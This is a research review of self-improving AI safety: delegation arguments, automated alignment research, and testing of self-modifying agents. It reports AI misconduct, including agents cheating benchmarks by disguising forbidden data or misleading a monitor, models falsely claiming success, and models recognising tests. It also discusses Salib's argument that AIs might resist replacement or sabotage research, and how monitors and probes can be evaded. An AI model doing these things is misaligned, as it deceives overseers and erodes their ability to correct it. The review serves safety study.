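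Christiano's promise is also limited, because he assumes only that the agent estimates as well as people do. The company's evaluators cannot tell whether the best of a hundred thousand plans is good or merely looks good. An assistant with the same ability might judge the plan faster, but its judgment would be no more trustworthy than theirs.

### Whether caution can be delegated

Christiano argued that developers can also delegate to the AI the problem of a careful AI falling behind its rivals. He reasoned that an AI with human-level reasoning would match humans at assessing how reliable a system is and at engineering reliable ones. This is partly why he saw little need for people to do such work in advance.

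He expected the number of risky steps to be small. Improvements multiply, as in the earlier influence arithmetic, so ten improvements of 30% each already produce a system far better than the original. Developers should therefore expect tens of changes rather than billions. They can also review small improvements together as one package. A company that waits until a package is worth 30% always has at least 77% (1/1.3) of the efficiency it could have had, so it loses less than a quarter of its speed and needs only one thorough review per package.

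Most errors also become apparent. Christiano worried mainly about a change that leaves the system behaving almost exactly as intended but subtly alters what it is trying to achieve. The system would then have a reason to hide the error. He thought developers could avoid this kind of bug much more easily than bugs in general. Earlier versions could watch their successors at work, and an unanticipated situation would be unlikely to cause several supervisory systems to fail at once.

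That argument is more convincing for hand-written software than for trained networks. A programmer would have to be unlucky to write a bug that changes a program's aims but leaves its behaviour intact. Training, however, can produce networks with different goals that pass the same tests, as with the planner. Christiano also remarked that AI design generally has no adversary searching for improbable flaws. The company's search program comes close to being such an adversary, and he later proposed security amplification to deal with such searches.

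Delegating checks to the AI also doesn't stop caution from slowing a company relative to its rival. Suppose both have AI systems that do research ten times as fast as people. If the company uses half of its AI labour to check changes, and the rival uses all of its AI labour to find new ones, the rival still finds improvements twice as fast. Delegation narrows the gap only if AI speeds up checking more than it speeds up finding improvements.

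Another worry is that the first AI might reject some valid form of reasoning and then design successors that reject it too. Christiano replied that an agent trying to make accurate predictions will come to accept whatever reasoning makes its predictions accurate. Taylor pointed out that feedback is lacking in philosophy, so this argument works better for arithmetic or physics.

### The toaster, the SAT solver and the textbook

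In the comments on *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, Wei Dai and Christiano argued about how well an AI must understand something before making it part of its reasoning. Dai thought people might one day show that a reasoning process is correct by understanding it completely. They could not do this if the process contained something opaque, such as a network trained to imitate a person. They would then have to show that the process leads to about the same results as a group of people thinking under ideal conditions.

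Christiano replied with an example in which an engineer who is less capable than he is in every respect designs a toaster for him. He watches the engineer build it, sees no tricks, and confirms that it makes toast. He doesn't understand, mathematically or philosophically, how the engineer came up with the design, yet using the toaster seems reasonable. He then asked about two objects closer to thinking, a textbook on relativity and a SAT solver, a program that tries to make a complicated logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false.

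Dai thought an AI could justify using each of these in a different way. It could show that the toaster has no influence on its reasoning, check the solver's answers, and perhaps confirm that the textbook contained nothing manipulative. He called a complex object "opaque" if nobody designed it to be easy to reason about, which makes it very hard to find out whether it has a property that matters for safety. An ordinary microprocessor is opaque because it may contain hidden flaws or backdoors, while one that its designers can prove correct is transparent.

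Christiano doubted that these reasons were sufficient, since even a toaster leaves its owner with new memories, which may affect later thoughts. He added that the solver's answers did not seem safe to use for anything if an arbitrarily powerful adversary produced them. The reply was that one could surely still use them to break encryption.

The two positions are compatible because problems differ in how many correct answers they have. An encrypted message may have only one key that opens it, so an adversary who must supply a working key has no choice about which to give. But a billion designs might satisfy a formula that describes the requirements for a new computer chip. The company can confirm that the solver's design meets every requirement, but the adversary may have chosen one with a weakness that the requirements do not mention. The solver can also report that a formula has no solution,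 which is much harder to confirm than a solution is.

Dai's last argument was that an AI facing superintelligent rivals needs more assurance than people do that a textbook is safe to use. People use each other's textbooks because long experience suggests that this rarely damages their thinking beyond repair. A reader with enough time might also have worked out a textbook's physics alone. But the AI's rivals could exploit a subtle mistake in a textbook that would never harm a human reader.

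A practical rule from this exchange is that the company may use a component without understanding how it finds its answers, as long as the company can check each one. How much protection this gives depends on the task.

| Use of the search program | What the company can check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the key to an encrypted file | Whether the key opens the file | Almost nothing about the answer, if only one key works |
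| Making training code run faster | Whether the new code gives the same results on test cases | Its behaviour in all other cases |
| Choosing a research plan | Whether each step is possible and affordable | Whether the plan is good or only looks good |
| Designing a successor | How the successor behaves in tests | How it will behave in situations that nobody has tried |

The rule works worst for the last two uses, which are also the most valuable. A research plan, like the textbook, is partly an attempt to persuade its readers. A successor will keep producing new answers after the check is over. The company also has to run the search program where it cannot do harm, because checking the result does not prevent side effects of the search.

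### How far ahead the guarantee must reach

Research on tiling aims at a guarantee for every later successor. Christiano's proposal to delegate suggests a more modest standard, that the next generation be at least as well placed as we are to handle the problem. People would then need to build only one trustworthy generation and leave it in a good position to build the next, rather than solve alignment for systems far beyond their understanding.

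*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a research programme built on this idea. People confirm that a first agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). That agent helps gather evidence that its successor is not scheming, the successor does the same for the next agent, and people hand over more of the work each time. The hope is that each increase in capability is small enough for the current agent to manage.

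In the company's case, a well-placed successor would need good intentions and the ability to judge systems more capable than itself. People would also have to be able to tell whether its judgments are sound. Bowkis and colleagues similarly say in a footnote that if the next agent will also do alignment research, the safety assessment must cover whether people can evaluate that research well enough to assess the agent after it. The successor also needs time. Even with excellent values, it is worse placed than its makers were if a rival has meanwhile cut the company's lead from a year to a week.

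Being equally well placed in every generation may not be enough either, because small risks add up over generations, as they do over ALBA's rounds. But if the first generation faces a 2% risk of failure and each generation halves the risk for the next, the chance that none ever fails is about 96%. So the modest standard is reasonable if there will be few generations, as Christiano expected, or if each one improves the position of the next. Otherwise the company still needs an argument about the whole sequence.

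### An AI that declines to improve itself

All of this assumes that the AI wants to modify itself once it can do so safely enough. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that many capable systems would refuse. People have reason to fear a more capable AI with different goals, and an AI has the same reason to fear an improved version of itself.

Salib, a law professor, imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a better one. If it copies its objective into the new system, and that objective counts only the paper clips each system makes itself, the two will compete for metal. The first AI could avoid this by connecting both systems to the same running score. But an AI may have learned to value something that went along with the score in training instead of the score itself, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The first AI might have come to value bending metal,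 while the second discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value that. The second would then make more paper clips, but the first would consider it a failure.

Experiments have produced simple cases of this. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest required a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

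Whether an AI would act on such a danger depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognise the risk and align an improved system with its own goals. Salib considers all six possible orders. He thinks recognising the risk is easiest and alignment hardest, so AI systems should understand the danger before they can avoid it. He predicts that progress would then pause at roughly human level, at least if the AIs could decide. The three orders in which an AI solves alignment before it can improve itself sound dangerous, but they would be likely only if alignment were easy, in which case people should soon solve it too.

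However, many improvements create no separate successor. An AI could use faster processors, consult a better search engine, run temporary copies of itself or train narrow tools. Salib replies that copies with self-centred goals would become competitors, and that even a large increase in speed might change a system's priorities. He accepts that improving hardware is a relatively low-risk but limited strategy. But an AI that retrains its own weights may end up with new goals, whether or not anyone calls the result a successor.

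The search program in the example does not change the assistant's weights, so the assistant might see no threat to its goals and approve the program, even though adding it invalidates the company's argument for safety. The assistant could also reject a successor that would be better for the company because the successor would not share some goal the assistant picked up in training. Salib suggests that AIs might sabotage human research to prevent people from developing more capable systems. If he is right about their incentives, the company has less reason to rely on an AI's judgment of its own replacement, whether the AI approves or rejects it.

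Current AI systems work on their successors when people tell them to, which suggests that refusal does little so far to slow self-improvement. This doesn't refute Salib, whose argument concerns AIs that act on their own goals.

### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could make other models safer. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for new ways to train small open models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, to reduce ten known failures: agreeing with a user's false beliefs, giving in to disguised harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in documents, seeking power, deceiving, making unsupported claims, showing social bias, violating privacy, gaming a reward and hiding uncertainty.

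Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitor, also based on Claude, inspected the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results and tried again.

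The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, while one that closed half of it on all three would score 50%. They also disqualified methods that clearly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

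For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further tests kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also did better than no training in almost all conversations with an automated auditor, which invented new situations to provoke the failure. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, which matters for a company that lets its assistant judge changes by a single score.

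For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. When Chen and colleagues gave new agents a human idea as a starting point, the agents did no better than those that chose their own direction.

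The contest was uneven, as the study acknowledges. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck also inflated it. The study therefore shows that agents can try many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour each compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers, but not that they have better research judgment.

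The agents mostly stayed close to known techniques. According to a version of the study on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, 98% of their methods for reducing agreement with users' false beliefs followed the same published approach. Two further runs accepted only methods that another model judged sufficiently novel. In the auditor's conversations, the winning method from the run on power seeking did much better than the usual approach, while the winner from the run on false beliefs did worse.

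One experiment came closer to the company's situation. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on a general index. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. A weaker model can thus improve a stronger one's measured behaviour. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

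The safeguards also had limits. Performance at following instructions fell for all ten main methods, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five cases. These methods still passed because the check used too few test questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in some it disguised forbidden training data or tried to mislead the monitor. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. The researchers warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

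### Work that is hard to check

Chen and colleagues chose their task because benchmarks could measure success. In much of alignment research, people have to decide what a measurement means. For instance, someone must decide whether good results in ten kinds of test are a reason to trust a successor with the company's computers. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call these decisions "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". Such tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgment about them is systematically flawed.

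The danger Bowkis and colleagues describe does not require an agent that is trying to cause harm. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. An agent may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Their hypothetical example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Even on tasks with clear criteria, current models do not always report their work honestly. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 impossible coding tasks, the model falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

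Combining the evidence can be harder than producing it. Suppose ten studies each find no sign that a successor is scheming, and each would miss real scheming half the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about one in a thousand. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and none of them can detect scheming if it is wrong. The chance that all ten would miss it is then at least one in ten. Even if every study was done competently and reported correctly, an assessment that assumed independent errors would understate this chance by a factor of about a hundred. Agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions.

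Scientists usually correct such errors by continuing to experiment. Physicists abandoned the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light, after experiments failed to detect it and a better theory made it unnecessary. But a developer that wrongly concludes a powerful successor is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want agents that perform fuzzy tasks reliably the first time. Developers could train agents on similar tasks with known answers and hope the skill carries over, or break a difficult judgment into parts that people can assess. They don't yet have a good way to confirm that either approach has worked, or to combine judgments whose errors are related.

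The company can still let its assistant propose changes, run experiments and look for faults in other systems' proposals, while people choose the tests and interpret the results. This division of labor becomes less useful as the assistant's work becomes harder to follow. To find out how soon that happens, Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with an agent's help, tries to find them.

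## Testing whether safe behaviour survives a modification

If the assistant proposes changes while people choose the tests, the company needs a way to tell whether a change has made the assistant less safe. Comparing its behaviour before and after a change is difficult because the assistant may answer the same question differently each time, and one modification may alter several things at once. Researchers have already built agents that modify themselves, and in several experiments these agents became less safe as they got better at their work.

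### A procedure for one change

Suppose the engineers want to know whether the search program would make the assistant less safe. They could proceed as follows.

1. Choose tests of the behaviour that the safety scheme should protect, such as refusing harmful requests and reporting failed experiments honestly. Run each test on the present assistant several times.
2. Decide which results would lead the company to reject or reverse the change, and write this down.
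3. Make one change to a copy of the assistant, and keep another copy as it was.
4. Give both copies the same tasks. Include some that nobody used while developing the change, and some of a kind that the assistant has never met.
5. If the change passes, install it but keep the old version. Repeat the tests after every later change.

Testing an unmodified copy as well shows which failures would have happened anyway. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) let a personal assistant revise its own instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback, then gave it and an unmodified copy the same 3,435 prompts. The modified assistant failed a safety check on 1,105 prompts, the unmodified copy failed on 833, and both failed on 591. Even this comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because an automatic search kept rewording the prompts to find ones on which only the modified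 assistant failed.

It can be hard to change only one thing at a time. Giving an agent notes on earlier tasks also lengthens its prompt, and the length alone might make it less careful. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this by replacing the notes with extra instructions of the same length. An agent running on GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful browser tasks before it had any notes, 51% with the notes and 38% with the extra instructions. The content of the notes therefore caused nearly all of the increase.

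A reversal rule is useful only if the company can carry it out. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends rehearsing the whole recovery, since an old prompt may not work with memory in a new format or with updated tools. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) adds that a strongly superhuman system with bad aims might prevent its own replacement, so developers could be unable to return to an earlier model.

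Retesting can be partly automatic. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a guard that replays every earlier test case after a change and rejects the change if the result on any case gets worse by more than a set amount, even if others improve. The guard can only find problems that its test cases trigger and that affect the properties it measures, and it depends on a reliable scorer. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that developers must recheck their earlier guarantees if the system revises how it makes or approves changes.

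When a package of changes fails a test, the company can undo the changes one at a time to find the cause. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) attributes the failure to a change if removing it stops the failure and keeps at least 60% of the package's improvement. This can miss the cause when either of two changes would produce the failure alone, because removing one leaves the other in place.

### What a clean result proves

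Suppose the modified assistant completes 3,000 safety tests without a failure. If each test independently has a chance *p* of failing, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, an assistant that handles a million requests a day could still fail a thousand times a day.

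This limit applies only to the kind of task the company tested. If the tests contain ordinary requests for research plans, they reveal little about how the assistant responds to someone trying to misuse it.

The tests also have to be independent. If the 3,000 tests consist of 30 scenarios with 100 small variations each, and the assistant always handles all variations of a scenario alike, the company has really run only 30 tests. The limit then rises to 9.5%. In less extreme cases, a common approximation for the effective number of tests is

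*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of variations per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 tests count for about 275, and the limit is roughly 1.1%.

If the present assistant sometimes fails, the company has to look for an increase in the failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level, it needs to test the present and modified copies on about 2,300 tasks each. It needs fewer if the two copies tend to fail on the same tasks.

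Running more tests does not correct a biased evaluator. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* simulated 3,000 campaigns, in each of which an overly optimistic evaluator judged ten proposed updates. When the bias was highest, a naive rule accepted harmful updates in 2,997 campaigns, whether the sample size was 5,000 or 80,000. A more cautious rule accepted no harmful updates, but it missed about a third of the useful ones when the sample was smallest. By the calculation above, zero failures in 3,000 campaigns is still consistent with a failure rate of 0.1%, and a real evaluator may be wrong in ways that the simulation did not include.

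### Tens of changes or billions

If each change independently carries a 1% chance of lasting harm, ten changes carry a 9.6% risk (1 − 0.99¹⁰). At 0.1% each, a thousand changes carry a 63% risk.

It matters whether Christiano was right to expect tens of changes instead of billions, because the acceptable risk per change depends on how many there are. To keep the total risk below 10%, ten changes could each carry a risk of about 1%, but a billion changes could each carry only about one in ten billion. Nobody could justify a claim that the risk from a change to an AI system is that low.

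But the company can't establish even the 1% figure by testing. That figure is the rate at which modifications do lasting harm, and the company has made only a few modifications. Running more tasks on one modified assistant only measures how often that assistant fails. If the company has made ten modifications and none did lasting harm, it can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 26%. Any further confidence has to come from understanding the modifications.

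The number of changes also depends on the system. An agent that writes notes to itself may change after every task. Testing changes in packages, as Christiano suggests, would help, but the developer would have to stop the agent from using new notes until someone had tested them.

*Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* also points out that related changes tend to fail together, which reduces the total risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company's safety argument is flawed. If it is, each change carries a 10% risk of harm, and otherwise the changes are harmless. The average risk per change is 1%, but ten changes carry a total risk of 6.5%, compared with 9.6% if the risks were independent. A thousand changes carry a total risk of 10%, whereas independent risks of 1% would make harm almost certain.

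Any failures are then more likely to come in groups. If the argument is flawed, there is a 26% chance that at least two of the ten changes do harm. Christiano wanted earlier versions to monitor their successors, but a version already damaged by the same flaw may not detect anything wrong. His claim is a good reason not to demand near-certainty about every small edit, but it doesn't show that the risk of each large change is low.

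Each round of testing adds some risk of passing a version that should fail. An assistant with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. If ten successive versions all have that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) deals with this by dividing one allowance for error among all changes. For example, a company with a total allowance of 5% could give the *k*th change a share of 5%/(*k*(*k* + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first change and about 0.05% for the tenth. The shares never add up to more than 5%. The tenth change would have to pass about 7,700 tests instead of 3,000.

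Sengupta's tests remain valid even if someone checks the results continually and stops testing when they look good enough, which would invalidate an ordinary test. However, he omitted the test for edits to the agent's code from his live coding runs because it took too long. He also regards it as unproven that the guarantees hold when an agent produces the data used to judge that agent.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

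*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known self-modifying coding agent. It began as a simple agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the program chose an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that scored well and had few descendants. The chosen agent read the logs of its own tests, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The program then tested the new version on coding tasks and kept it if it could still edit code.

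The best agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Results were worse in two control experiments, one in which a fixed agent made all the changes and one without the archive. The best agent's code also outperformed the original code when Zhang and colleagues replaced the model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the original.

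Results on another benchmark, Polyglot, show why held-out tasks matter. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but the best agent reached only 30.7% on the full benchmark, probably because it had done well on the 50 tasks partly by chance.

The agents discovered sensible but familiar improvements. They learned to replace a few lines instead of rewriting a whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments and found no evidence of malicious behaviour, but the two benchmarks measured only coding. They also report that one agent raised its score on a chosen metric without solving the problem the metric was meant to measure.

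*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems that extend the idea. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates whole lines of descent, and Live-SWE-Agent modifies its own tools while working. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it chose and archived agents, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. A developer who had approved the old procedure would need to examine the new one.

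### When agents improve and become less safe

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured safety before and after several kinds of self-modification. In one experiment, an agent spent three rounds solving software problems and wrote down strategies that had worked. Its underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, did not change. The agent refused 159 of 160 requests for malicious code before it had these notes, but only 87 with them.

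In another experiment, a program searched for a better way to organise an agent's work on coding problems. After 20 rounds, the agent's refusal rate had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final version produced three answers and combined them in a step that favoured more detailed solutions, which could also be more harmful when the request was for malicious code. The company's search program would do something similar with a hundred thousand plans.

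Safety can decline gradually or suddenly. Models trained on problems they had made up became steadily less safe over 200 training steps. A simulated customer service agent behaved consistently for dozens of rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. Its safety collapsed at round 60, so a test at round 50 would have missed the change. However, the researchers used only ten test questions at each stage.

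Simple repairs helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original rate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has since adopted similar tests for changes to memory and tools.

Zhao and colleagues found that safety declined in all seven models they tested, on each of three benchmarks, even though the agents had stored notes only from harmless tasks. They think this is because the notes cover how to complete tasks but not when to stop. Including examples of refusals made the agents safer, but also led them to refuse harmless requests.

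Performance tests can miss a loss of safety. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) examined 21 combinations of an agent and a method for saving reusable skills. Saving skills improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. An agent may save an unsafe step as part of a useful procedure.

In *SEABench*, modified assistants failed 316 of 720 final safety tests (43.9%), while the unmodified copies failed none. Das and colleagues had searched for tests that the unmodified copies would pass, so these figures show that such failures exist, but not how common they are. Changes to tools caused the most trouble. One assistant wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only when asked, although it should have removed them by default.

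### Discovered algorithms and architectures

AI systems have also designed algorithms that run outside their own systems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to alter the better ones and scores the results with an evaluator that the user usually supplies. According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), AlphaEvolve's applications include scheduling work in data centres, speeding up matrix multiplication and designing hardware circuits. All three could help a company build its next AI model more cheaply.

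These algorithms may be new, but the company can often check their important properties. For example, it can check that a faster way to multiply matrices gives the right answer, and the rest of the training process can stay the same. An open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, which suggests the general approach does not depend on one laboratory's private system.

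Changes to architecture are closer to what worries the company. In 2025, ASI-Arch's developers claimed that their system had discovered better designs for linear attention, which needs less computation than the mechanism a Transformer normally uses to relate each token to the others. Other researchers disputed this. Even if the claim is right, the designs are variations on a known kind of architecture, and a better benchmark score does not show whether an existing safety argument still applies.

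| Experiment | Level changed | How new the component was |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Tools and surrounding code | Variations on known tools and ways of working |
| Self-training in Shao and colleagues | Weights | Known training methods with tasks that the model generated |
| Stored experience in Shao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues | Prompts and memory | A known technique with new contents |
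| *SEABench* | Instructions, memory and tools, tested separately | New rules and tools of familiar kinds |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs and circuit designs outside the model | Sometimes new algorithms, but with a separate evaluator |
| ASI-Arch | Architecture | Claimed variations on linear attention |

Safety fell in the experiments that measured it, even though none of them introduced a fundamentally new technique. The models' original safety training had apparently not prepared them for notes and tools they wrote themselves.

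### From new code to new learning algorithms

Most of these agents changed text or code around a fixed network, so their failure rates are a poor guide to what a new learning algorithm would do. Such changes may also account for less of the progress in AI than changes to the network itself. Sengupta found that the choice of base model had the largest effect on his agent's performance. Of 52 software problems, his additions helped one strong model solve four more and another solve five more.

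Self-training is a closer test because it changes the model's weights. When Shao and colleagues gave one self-trained model additional safety training, its share of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training. But people had designed and understood the self-training method. The Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite the code that trains its model, but Zhang and colleagues left that for future work because of the cost.

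Testing a new learning algorithm also requires a different comparison. If the network stays fixed, any consistent difference between the two copies comes from the code or text around it. A new algorithm produces a different network, but so does rerunning the old algorithm from different random starting weights. To separate the algorithm's effect from chance, the company would need to train several networks with each algorithm on the same data.

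Asking one network thousands of questions measures the safety of only that network, not of others trained with the same algorithm. If the company trains five networks with the new algorithm and all five are safe, the chance that the next one is unsafe could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. Five full-sized training runs may already be unaffordable. Smaller networks are cheaper to train, but they may lack the abilities that would make a flaw dangerous, such as planning well enough to mislead an evaluator.

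A reasonable compromise is to train many small networks, then fewer at each larger size, and write down in advance what change in safety should stop the process. If the results get steadily worse with size, the company can stop before the largest run. This method would still miss a problem that appears only at full size.

### What behavioural tests miss

An AI system may recognise that it is being tested. One study that Lermen cites measured how well Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, it would correctly pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A system that recognises tests could behave well only when it is being tested, though recognising a test does not prove bad intentions.

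A system may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that it recognised the test in 29% of test transcripts, but its output mentioned this in only about 1%. When researchers suppressed this activity, misaligned behaviour increased modestly.

If a modification makes the company's assistant better at recognising tests, the modified copy may fail fewer of them and appear safer, which can distort the comparison between the two copies. Tests that closely resemble ordinary work would be harder to recognise. The company can also compare test results with a sample of what the assistant does after release.

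Other failures depend on circumstances that a test cannot easily reproduce. The company can give the assistant a simulated bank account, but not months of real influence over a business, and a bad plan may take longer than the test to cause harm. If evaluators overlook a subtle flaw in a research plan, the assistant can also repeat that flaw every time it takes the test and still pass.

### Whether inspection works on a new architecture

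Reading the assistant's written reasoning could reveal some failures before they happen. Das and colleagues built a monitor that combined small classifiers with a language model and tested it on reasoning from Kimi K2.5. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It prevented about 90% of the harm after changes to instructions or memory, but only 54.8% after changes to tools, because an agent's reasoning could look harmless even when the tool it called caused harm. An architecture that reasons in hidden states would leave such a monitor less text to check.

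Researchers can instead inspect the hidden states. A common method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a network's hidden states whether, for example, the network is treating a situation as a test. The researchers collect cases in which they know the answer, record the hidden states in each case and train the probe to predict the answer from them. They then check the probe on new cases.

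The procedure can be repeated on any architecture with accessible hidden states, but the probe itself usually can't be reused on another network. The same position in the hidden state may mean something different, or the hidden state may have a different length. Even another month of training on the same network can change where the information is stored, so the company should recheck the old probe afterwards. For a new architecture, it will usually need to collect new hidden states and train a new probe.

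Some methods depend more closely on the architecture. A tool that traces which earlier tokens a Transformer attends to cannot be used on a network without attention. A network that feeds its hidden states back into itself may spread one piece of reasoning over many passes, so a probe that examines a single layer at a single moment could miss it.

Before relying on an inspection method, the company could train small networks with the new architecture and give some of them a known hidden fault, such as sabotaging code when a certain name appears. A separate team that didn't know which networks were faulty would then use the method to find them. If the team found all 20 planted faults, the company could say with 95% confidence that the method misses fewer than about 14% of faults of that kind. The company would also have to count false alarms. Faults that arise naturally may be harder to find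 than planted ones.

Besides inspecting the network, the company would have to examine how the search program scores plans and which ones it rejects. The program might select a misleading plan even if the network is not deceptive.
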